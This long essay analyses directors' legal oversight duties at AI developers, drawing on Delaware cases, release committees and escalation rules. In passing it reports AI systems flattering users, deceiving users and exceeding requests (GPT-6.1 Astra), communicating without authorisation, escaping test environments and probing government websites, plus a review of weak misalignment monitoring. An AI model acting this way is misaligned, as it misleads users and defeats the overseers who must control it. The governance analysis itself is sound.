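Clovis kept telling the public that the rate was about 60 percent, and raised roughly $600 million in two offerings. In November 2015 it disclosed a confirmed rate of 28 to 34 percent, and its shares fell 70 percent.

Slights expected the directors to watch Roci's trial closely because the drug was so important to Clovis. In his view, a careful observer of red flags keeps watching the regulatory issues most central to the company. Several directors had long careers in medicine or biotechnology, and the rule as alleged was simple, so he could infer that they understood the slides. He also refused, at that stage, to let them rely on managers' assurances, because the slides contradicted those assurances.

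The directors said that US drug regulators allowed unconfirmed results in interim reports. Slights could not resolve that dispute at the start of the case, when a judge must assume that the facts the stockholders allege are true. He also warned that the stockholders might struggle to prove that the directors' inaction caused the loss, since Roci might not have worked anyway.

Boeing's directors read about problems along with managers' efforts to solve them, whereas Clovis's stockholders alleged that its directors read figures contradicting the company's public statements and did nothing.

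### How far an evaluation protocol is like a trial protocol

An AI developer's evaluation protocol specifies in advance which tests staff will run on a model and what result requires more safeguards. A clinical trial protocol similarly fixes the measure of success before anyone sees the data. Both can be legally binding, and both can determine whether a company's most important product reaches customers.

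The closest parallel to Clovis would be a board that knows a test result is provisional while the company presents it as final. Suppose directors read on a slide that staff ran the biological weapons tests on an early version of a model and did not repeat them on the release version. The company then publishes the results as if they described the released model. A court would probably see much the same problem as at Clovis, particularly if some directors had built or tested such models.

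The comparison with drug trials is imperfect. A drug company must agree its protocol with the regulator before the trial begins, and cannot win approval if it ignores the protocol, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its own safety rules. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the highest thresholds, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). There may be good reasons for the rewrite, since most of the document dates from 2023, but directors who approve a change can then say that the company followed its rules.

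The rules for releasing AI models are also less precise than the trial protocol in *Clovis*, under which a second scan either confirmed a tumour's shrinkage or did not. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows a model with a "High" capability to be deployed once its risks are "sufficiently minimized", and honest people can disagree about when that is. A *Clovis* claim is therefore more plausible where the protocol requires something definite, such as a named test or an approval by a named person, than where it calls for judgment.

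### Six warnings about AI

No court has classified any of the warnings below, so each label is an inference from Boeing, Clovis and Regions Bank.

#### A capability threshold crossed in testing

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold for critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested stronger protections.

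A court would probably call this a yellow flag. No law forbids developing a model with these abilities, the tests had worked as designed, and managers were responding. But the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. OpenAI describes the framework as the foundation of its approach, which suggests that it is among the rules SB 53 obliges the company to follow. If it is, directors would face a red flag on learning that work had continued without the safeguards.

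#### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team noticed models communicating in unauthorised ways and reaching the internet in late May 2026, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was.

Nothing public shows that the directors had heard about the May warning before the break-in, so for them it was probably not a red flag. The question is harder for officers. An officer who was responsible for containing models, and who understood but ignored the May warning, could face a claim under the McDonald's ruling. OpenAI's account suggests instead that people who could have acted did not grasp what others had seen, which is closer to carelessness than to bad faith. California's lawsuit may produce evidence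 either way.

The incident is a red flag for any similar incident later. The harm was serious and specific, a state says it was illegal, and the directors know about it. OpenAI also called it a "warning shot", so it could hardly call it a routine risk later. The response so far looks like one a court would protect. OpenAI (2026) announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review and was receiving regular briefings on new controls. OpenAI also paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. The directors' position would be much weaker if they learned that the new controls were not working and let the tests continue.

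#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk low. A year earlier, in the pilot version of the exercise, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated it "very low".

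METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

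A court would probably call the review a yellow flag, because METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion and did not accuse it of breaking any law. In the Marriott case, board updates about cybersecurity measures that needed improvement did not count as red flags either.

The withheld examples deserve more of the directors' attention than the general criticism. If directors had seen them and knew that the public report misrepresented the monitoring, stockholders could compare them to Clovis's directors. SB 53 also penalises some misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic's directors knew this, but they should ask to see what METR saw. METR's reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. For example, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report for its review.

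#### Testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive acts. Before the launch, some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users. The company began withdrawing the update within days and later said launching it had been "the wrong call".

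The testers' doubts were probably not even a yellow flag for directors, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the board heard them. The doubts were also too vague to reveal a legal violation. Managers who weigh such doubts against favourable data are making a business decision, and quick withdrawal would further weaken any claim of bad faith.

After the update, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that this behaviour could raise mental health concerns, and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other measurements looked good. If testers raised the same doubt again and managers overrode it without explanation, directors who heard of it would now have a much clearer warning. The families' lawsuits over GPT-4o's original launch in 2024 are separate and depend on what people inside OpenAI knew then.

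#### Repeated complaints of harm to users

A single complaint that a chatbot encouraged someone to harm himself is an allegation, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will receive many such complaints. A court would probably treat a monthly count of them as a yellow flag, particularly if managers investigated the complaints and adjusted the model.

Several complaints about the same failure could amount to a red flag, as the warnings did in Regions Bank. The case would be strongest if the complaints showed that a companion chatbot lacked the suicide-prevention protocol that California's SB 243 requires, because they would concern legal risk and a later death in similar circumstances would be closely connected to them. Directors would still have to know about the pattern, so a report that gives only the total number of complaints could hide the red flag from them. The McDonald's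 directors knew of many harassment complaints and still won because they had responded. Directors of an AI company who change the product in response to complaints could expect the same protection.

#### A regulator's letter

A regulator's letter is more likely to be a red flag than a user's complaint, because it usually concerns the law and comes from someone who can enforce it. The Boeing case shows why the letter's contents matter. Directors learn very little from a line in a board report saying that the company has received "an inquiry", but when a letter is addressed to the board, there is no doubt that they were told.

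A court would probably treat the September 2025 letter from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to OpenAI's board as a red flag for similar deaths, though a defendant could answer that the attorneys general demanded safety in general without identifying a particular violation. A letter that named a missing protocol or a skipped test would be harder to dismiss. In either case, the directors could reasonably contest a regulator's view of the law if their lawyers gave them good grounds.

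### Responding to a warning

Delaware law does not prescribe a procedure for responding to red flags. The steps below are inferred from what helped the directors of Boeing and McDonald's and what hurt the directors of Clovis and Regions Bank. They also suit yellow flags, with longer deadlines.

1. Acknowledge the warning. The directors or their committee should confirm that they have received it and find out exactly what it concerns, including the subject of any regulator's letter. Drug regulators wrote to Clovis on 14 October 2015 about violations in the Roci trial, and the stockholders say the board learned of several of them only on 10 December.

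2. Assign it to someone. A named officer should investigate and report back to a named committee. If the warning criticises the officer's own team, somebody else should do it. Debevoise also advises boards to assign responsibility for their most important risks clearly.

3. Set a date. The officer needs a deadline for reporting back, and the company needs one for ending any violation. Yim and his co-authors suggest moving faster where people could die, where a violation has gone on for a long time or where it concerns the company's central legal risks. If a model may be breaking the law while staff investigate, directors should ask at once whether to restrict it, because Regions Bank's directors got into trouble over what they allowed to continue in the meantime.

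4. Decide what to do. The directors can order a fix, delay a release, withdraw a product or conclude that managers are already doing enough. Deciding to do nothing more can also be a good faith decision if the directors considered the evidence and had a reason. The business judgment rule normally protects the choice, but not a decision to keep breaking the law because stopping would cost too much.

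5. Check the result. After the July 2026 security problem, OpenAI's staff closed the route they knew about and restarted the tests, and the models soon found another way out. The directors should therefore ask for evidence that a remedy has worked, such as a repeated test, and change the plan if it has not. Boeing's efforts on false certifications had not succeeded by 2023, but managers had measured the results, told the directors and increased training, and that was enough for Zurn.

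## Passing warnings to the board and between companies

Directors can respond only to warnings that reach them. According to people who worked at OpenAI or sat on its board, its directors learned late or by chance about releases in 2022 and 2023, some of them reviewed by the Deployment Safety Board and some not. Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Sam Altman and others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. A jury rejected the suit in May, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The witnesses testified under oath, but Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, and his lawyers were seeking testimony that would damage Altman.

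### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022 Microsoft let Bing users in India talk to an early version of GPT-4 that the joint board had not yet reviewed. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, described the episode to the jury in May 2026. She said the model posed no great risk, but OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's xAI, but that comparison, even if correct, does not address her point about India.

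Press reports go further than her testimony. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, which found that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also reports that Altman failed to tell the board. But according to Madhyamam, OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time, so Altman may have had nothing to disclose at that meeting. OpenAI staff could have objected to the proposed test without anyone telling the leadership that Microsoft had gone ahead.

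Microsoft's statements changed over time. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India "based on earlier models" in late 2020, which left open whether the tests later switched to GPT-4. Another spokesman, Frank Shaw, then told The New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the April 2026 investigation, though it may have come earlier. In October 2023 Microsoft had listed GPT-4 among the models that went through joint review. That listing and the later confirmation can both be true if the review came after the test.

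#### Who had a duty to act

The Microsoft staff who ran the test owed their duties to Microsoft. If they went ahead against OpenAI's advice, they did so deliberately, not carelessly. But a manager who thought a small test was harmless and useful to Microsoft was not acting in bad faith toward the company. No statute required the review in 2022, so skipping it probably broke, at most, an agreement with OpenAI, and a court would very likely treat the choice as a business decision.

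Nothing public shows that Microsoft's directors knew about the test in 2022. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have used the chatbot months before its troubled launch. A director who read that could have asked which model they had used and whether the joint board had approved it. Failing to ask was careless at worst, especially as Microsoft was telling reporters about "earlier models".

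In 2022, OpenAI's directors ran the nonprofit, so only Delaware's attorney general could realistically have sued them. McCauley knew something and had good reason to raise it with her colleagues, but a low-risk test that broke no law was a yellow flag at most. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored", which suggests inattention, and that falls short of bad faith. Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards at the time and could have asked questions at either, but nothing public suggests that he knew about the incident.

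Another episode from the same winter looks more serious because the directors had wrong information about a safeguard they were relying on, whereas on India they had lacked information. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, then a director, later learned it had approved only one. Delaware law would protect the directors for believing their chief executive in good faith, but once Toner knew the truth, they had reason to ask for the joint board's decisions in writing. Altman would have acted in bad faith only if he knew his statement was false, and the account doesn't establish whether he did.

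### The exemption Altman described

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, said in a video deposition shown to the jury that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the joint board's review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. She made sure the model went through review, according to AI Directory.

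The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo claimed in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If he meant the same model, his claim contradicts Murati's sworn account that the review took place.

Altman replied in general terms on the stand, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He might have misunderstood something a lawyer told him. Murati was testifying to her own understanding, and she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. An officer who invents a legal clearance to get around a safety check is acting in bad faith, while one who misunderstands a lawyer's advice is careless at most. Either way, OpenAI would have had little to recover, because Murati caught the problem before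 it did any harm.

Murati acted as an officer in her position should by checking the claim at its source and having the model reviewed. She probably also had a duty to tell the directors, since officers must report upward and a board would want to know that its chief executive had misstated legal advice. The directors could only have learned this from her or Kwon. She eventually shared doubts about Altman's leadership with directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

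David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert on nonprofit governance. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had skipped the review and falsely told others that none was needed. Schizer said a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. His testimony described nonprofit custom, which sets a higher standard than Delaware's test for personal liability. Still, he and Campbell make a similar point. Stockholders have no damages to sue for if the model is harmless, but directors who overlook one false exemption will find it harder to claim surprise if a later one involves a dangerous model.

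OpenAI's directors acted on their concerns about Sam Altman in November 2023 by removing him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within days after staff and Microsoft objected. Under Delaware law, a failed remedy is not normally evidence of bad faith. Microsoft lacked a clear explanation for the removal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

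### How directors learned about ChatGPT

Toner testified by video that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She saw screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and that she concluded Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

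Her testimony is awkward for Altman, who as chief executive should have told the directors about a major launch. It is also awkward for the directors, because a board that knows it is not getting reports and does nothing about it comes close to the conscious failure described in Stone v. Ritter. Toner and her colleagues could reasonably answer that no AI law governed the launch, that few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular, and that the board dismissed the chief executive within a year. A court would probably find the board careless at worst.

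McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. With those doubts, they could hardly have kept relying on his reports in good faith. They needed another source of information, and could not easily have judged the models themselves. Toner described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut test of safety.

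### Escalation rules

Delaware law does not prescribe rules for passing warnings upward. The rules below are inferences from what went wrong at OpenAI and Microsoft, and a company could probably meet the legal minimum with fewer.

#### Exemptions from review

Murati had to ask Kwon what the legal department had decided because she had only Altman's word for it. Only the release committee should be able to exempt a model from review. For models above a capability threshold, only the directors' own safety committee should have that power. Lawyers can advise on whether a law or contract requires a review, but whether the company should do one is a broader question. If two companies review models jointly, one company's lawyers should not be able to waive the review for both.

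An exemption should be a short signed document that gives the exact version of the model, the review it will skip, the reason, the maximum number of users and an expiry date. Staff should not launch the model until they have seen the document. If someone claims an exemption but cannot produce the document, the model goes to review.

The rules also need to define a release. The joint board reviewed models before their "first release or downstream deployment", and a Microsoft manager could have honestly thought that a small trial on Bing was neither. A better definition covers any use by people outside the two companies, however few they are and whatever country they are in.

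#### Deadlines

The 24-hour limits in this table follow Boeing's target for serious incidents.

| Event | Who reports it | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A management committee exempts a model below the threshold | Chair of that committee | Directors' safety committee | Next regular report |
| A team wants an exemption above the threshold | Head of the product team | Directors' safety committee, which decides | Before any outside user has access |
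| A company plans to release a model over its partner's objection | General counsel of each company | Directors' safety committee of each company | Before launch |
| A model has reached users without review or exemption | Whoever finds out, through the head of safety | Directors' safety committee of each company | 24 hours |
| Executives disagree about whether a model has approval | General counsel | Chair of the directors' safety committee | 24 hours, and before launch |

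The release committee needs a deadline too, because a product team that waits for weeks without an answer has a reason to go around it. If the committee misses its deadline, the question should pass to the directors' safety committee, and the delay should never count as approval.

#### A route around the chief executive

Chief executives usually sit on their own boards, as Altman did, so a warning sent to "the board" also reaches the chief executive, even when the warning is about them. The head of safety, the general counsel and the company's representatives on any joint board should be able to write to the chair of a committee of outside directors without asking permission or copying in the chief executive.

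OpenAI had no working route for passing warnings to the board in 2023, so people improvised. According to Fortune (2026), Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a director, confirmed at the trial that he had written the board a memo criticising Altman. He said in an earlier deposition that most of his evidence came from Murati and that he had not checked it with others. After receiving the memo, the directors acted quickly and could not persuade the company's executives and staff that they were right. A standing route would give directors time to have their own lawyer test the claims and, unless the chief executive might destroy evidence, to hear his side. Ambitious executives could still abuse it, which is a good reason to check every serious claim with a second source.

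Directors also learn informally that reviews have been skipped. McCauley's experience suggests that a director who does should report it in writing to the committee chair within a day.

#### Notice to both companies

Microsoft decided to run the India test with OpenAI's model, so both boards needed to know. The companies' contract should require each to notify the other's general counsel and directors' safety committee when it releases a model subject to joint review without that review. The notice can be brief, stating which model was released, where, to how many users, what check the company skipped and whether the model is still available. The contract should also let members of the joint board tell their own directors what they learn there, because confidentiality could otherwise stop them.

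Companies may resist notice clauses because they now compete and do not want to reveal launch plans. Leaving product details out of the notices would address most of that concern. Their lawyers may also point out, correctly, that receiving a notice makes a director easier to sue. But a board that rejected a notice clause for that reason would create evidence that it preferred not to know. OpenAI would now need similar clauses with other cloud providers if they can offer its models before a review.

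### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

A reporting route is useful only if staff dare to use it. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over allegations that they shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three denied mishandling sensitive information in an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, another oversight body. They wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

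Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

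OpenAI replied that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In the statement, OpenAI did not specify what the three had shared. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, since details of how a model escaped its test environment could help an attacker. Outsiders cannot tell which side is right without knowing what the researchers sent and what rules the policy set.

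The dispute matters for oversight law because the letter went to a committee of directors. Boeing's stockholders could not show that its directors knew of employees' accounts of retaliation, but members of OpenAI's committee could not deny knowing of this complaint. The complaint alone is probably a yellow flag, because OpenAI has given a lawful reason for the dismissals. The committee could respond in good faith by having someone independent of the managers involved review the investigation. The most revealing question would be whether other employees who sent METR similar material kept their jobs.

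California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report what they reasonably believe is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Companies therefore need a written policy on what staff may tell each outside evaluator and each partner on a joint board, with a named person who can decide unclear cases the same day. Nobody should need clearance to report anything to the directors' safety committee.

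Directors should also be told before the company dismisses an employee who recently raised a safety concern. They need not have a veto, since raising a concern should not make anyone impossible to dismiss, but they can ask for the evidence while the employee still has a job. Afterwards they should watch how many concerns staff raise. A sharp fall after a dismissal could mean that the company has become safer or that employees have stopped reporting, and directors would have to talk to staff without managers present to find out which.

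## Giving a committee the power to stop a release

Once a warning reaches the right people, someone must be able to stop the release. At OpenAI, a committee of directors has that power. Anthropic leaves the decision to its executives and board. It is unclear from the public record what the Deployment Safety Board could block.

### Whether good faith requires a stop power

Good faith does not require directors to give a committee the power to stop a release. Under Caremark and Stone v. Ritter, directors must make an effort to monitor the company and respond to problems, and no Delaware decision has required them to give a committee a veto. Directors can already stop a release themselves, because section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts the company's business under the board's direction. Giving a committee the same power is useful mainly because the committee can act between board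 meetings and its members are more likely to understand the test results.

Under Massey, directors cannot knowingly let the company break the law, so they sometimes have to stop a release. If a large developer's published framework requires a committee's approval before release, launching without that approval would probably violate California's SB 53. That gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep vetoes out of published frameworks.

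A release committee that must vote to release or hold each model also gives directors evidence that someone considered stopping the release. In the 2021 Boeing case, stockholders alleged that the board had not considered grounding the 737 MAX after the first crash, although a director later told the press that it had. If a committee had been required to vote on whether the aircraft should keep flying, the board would have been unlikely to overlook the question.

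The proof is weaker if the committee never holds back a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in late 2025 whether it had ever halted one, because its proceedings are confidential. Stockholders who obtained the company's documents might find out.

### Overruling a committee

People who reject a recommendation to stop a release can face legal risk. But suppose a release committee asks for a six-week delay because staff have not finished testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the directors question the committee, order tighter limits on what the model will say about biology, and then release it, the business judgment rule very probably protects them.

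If the chief executive rejects the same recommendation in a one-line message the night before a launch, and the directors know it, that alone would probably not prove bad faith, because a lawful release is still a business decision. But stockholders would have a specific written warning and no sign that anybody had weighed it, and early in a case a judge must draw reasonable inferences in their favour. The directors would be in much more danger if the committee had said that the release would break the company's own framework, because the warning would then be about compliance with the law.

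OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses only part of this problem. It requires OpenAI to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, but does not require the chief executive to record why they rejected a recommendation. The company's newer Frontier Governance Framework helps somewhat by requiring a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail. Executives could still write one without answering the committee's objection. A safer rule would require whoever overrules the committee to answer each objection in writing before launch and send the answers to the directors.

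Executives may want to overrule a committee because a competitor has already released something similar. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards in that case, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. If SB 53 makes the framework binding, executives who used a competitor's release to justify lowering safeguards without meeting those conditions would be breaking the law.

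Ending formal recommendations would remove the best evidence that the company reviews its models, and staff would still put their objections in emails. Some executives might still think the company would be safer without them, because no document would show that executives had overruled a recommendation.

### What existing bodies can stop

#### OpenAI

When OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Sam Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent committee led by Kolter, without Altman. Executives would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it could, along with the full board, delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

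Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk. The committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse one or order a different course. But the framework does not require executives to wait for the committee, so the board could reverse a release after users already have the model.

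The committee gained a stronger power in October 2025. Before OpenAI could reorganise, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's Kathy Jennings set out her terms in a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta put his in a memorandum of understanding. Under these terms the committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the for-profit's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer.

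Because the committee can halt a release whatever the model scored against the thresholds, a court would probably expect more of its members. They could not answer a claim by saying they had no power to stop a dangerous model that scored below a threshold. The attorneys general can enforce these terms, but stockholders probably cannot do so directly. No court has decided whether releasing a model despite the committee's halt would count as a legal risk, since neither document is a statute, regulation or court order. Directors who knew of the halt would still struggle to call the release an ordinary business decision.

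The committee seems to have less control over the thresholds. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee would approve a new integrated safety framework. By 2026 the company was promising only to present the committee with material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework "for oversight". For the European Union, OpenAI gives oversight of systemic risk to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. Those directors do not automatically sit on the foundation's committee, so a lawyer has to establish which board received a warning.

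#### Anthropic

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to be told before the decision took effect, but neither had to approve it. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic replaced it with a narrower commitment to delay, which depends partly on its lead over competitors. Anthropic revises the policy often, so a lawyer should check the version in force when a model was released.

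Anthropic's directors can still stop any release through their ordinary authority over the company, whether or not the policy mentions it.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Fortune's description of the filing that month, the trust can elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. Trustees who thought a model was dangerous could not stop its release themselves. They could elect different directors, which might correct a pattern of bad decisions but would be too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week.

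#### The Deployment Safety Board

Witnesses in the Musk trial said the joint board approved models and enhancements, which suggests that the companies needed its consent. But Microsoft's test in India shows that one company could give users a model without it. No public document gives the joint board a way to enforce a refusal, so its power probably rested on a promise between the two companies. Either could have sued if the other broke that promise, but neither had much reason to damage the partnership over a small test.

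### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Jain also said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

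Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or scrapped it. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) likely explains the difference, reporting that OpenAI dropped this version but would build later ones from the same base model. The decision had a commercial cost, as it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

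The reasons for the decision are fairly clear, but OpenAI has not said publicly who made it. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and Jain explained the decision. Neither she nor the press accounts attribute it to the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee or Altman. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, who could have been Jain. The directors' committee could also have used its power to halt the model. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who researches AI governance at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made".

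Who halted GPT-6.1 Astra, and when the directors learned of it, would matter in a lawsuit over a later model. If the directors' committee halted it after reading its test results, OpenAI's directors would have strong evidence that warnings reach them and that they act on them. If executives decided alone and told the directors afterwards, the episode would be evidence that the company can stop a model, but much weaker evidence of board oversight. If the directors first heard from The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, stockholders could use the episode against them.

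OpenAI's decision to reject GPT-6.1 Astra for deceiving users sets a standard for its next models. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can argue that a model with dangerous abilities is safe because it shows "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour such as deception. If directors learn that a successor deceives users as often as Astra did, they will know that the company recently rejected a model for the same reason. They could still approve the successor if, for example, monitoring had improved, but they would need to explain the change.

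Stockholders who lost money because of the delay would be unlikely to win a lawsuit, because the business judgment rule protects a decision to hold a model as much as a decision to release one.

### Designing a joint release board's stop power

The suggestions below are judgments about what would work and what would look like good faith in court.

#### Unanimity or a majority

A majority vote is quick and prevents one stubborn member from blocking every release. But Microsoft's members and one OpenAI member could outvote the rest of OpenAI's safety staff, and OpenAI's directors would have to answer for a model that most of their own experts opposed. Requiring unanimity prevents that but also lets any member hold up a launch to win a concession on something else.

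A better arrangement would give each company one vote, which its head of safety casts after hearing from the others. Releasing a model would need both votes, so either company could hold it. This errs towards delay, so it needs a quick and well-documented way to override a hold.

#### A veto over the partner's product

A partner's staff are under less pressure to meet the developer's launch date, so they may be more willing to object. Microsoft also has a large financial interest in avoiding a disaster at OpenAI. However, the companies now compete, and either could use a safety veto to delay the other's product while finishing its own.

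The companies could reduce this danger by requiring joint consent only when Microsoft puts an OpenAI model into a Microsoft product, since that decision benefits from both OpenAI's knowledge of the model and Microsoft's knowledge of the product. Microsoft's members could have the right to briefly delay OpenAI's own launches while OpenAI's directors consider their objection. OpenAI would have the same right over Microsoft's own models if the joint board reviewed them.

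#### How long a stop lasts

OpenAI has tried both fixed and open-ended pauses. The training pause it announced after the Hugging Face incident lasted two weeks, but its largest planned run was on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In late September it paused training of its latest models after its agents acted in unexpected ways on government websites, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

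A stop of fixed length forces a decision, but a product team can wait for it to end. An open-ended stop makes the release depend on evidence, although nobody outside the company can check whether executives have become "confident". The joint board could hold a model until it passes a named test and review the hold every two weeks. If the board missed a review, the hold would continue.

#### Who may override a stop

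The directors' safety committee of the company releasing the product is a better choice than the two chief executives to decide whether to override a stop. Its members owe that company the duty of oversight, and the chief executives are the people most likely to want the launch. The committee may take longer than they would and know less about the model, so it should hear from both the person who imposed the stop and the product team.

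Before the release, the committee should sign a written decision that answers the objections, lists any extra safeguards and names the members who disagreed. The partner should receive a copy, with commercial details removed. Where a product needs both companies' consent, one company's directors should not be able to override the other's refusal.

#### Emergencies

An emergency stop cannot wait for a joint board to meet. OpenAI already lets relatively junior staff stop some research. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI says it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A joint board could similarly let either company's safety lead on duty suspend a model, and the board would then decide within 24 hours whether the suspension should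 continue.

Suspending a released model can do harm too, because businesses and hospitals may depend on it. The safety lead should therefore be able to switch off a dangerous feature or restrict new users without withdrawing the whole model.

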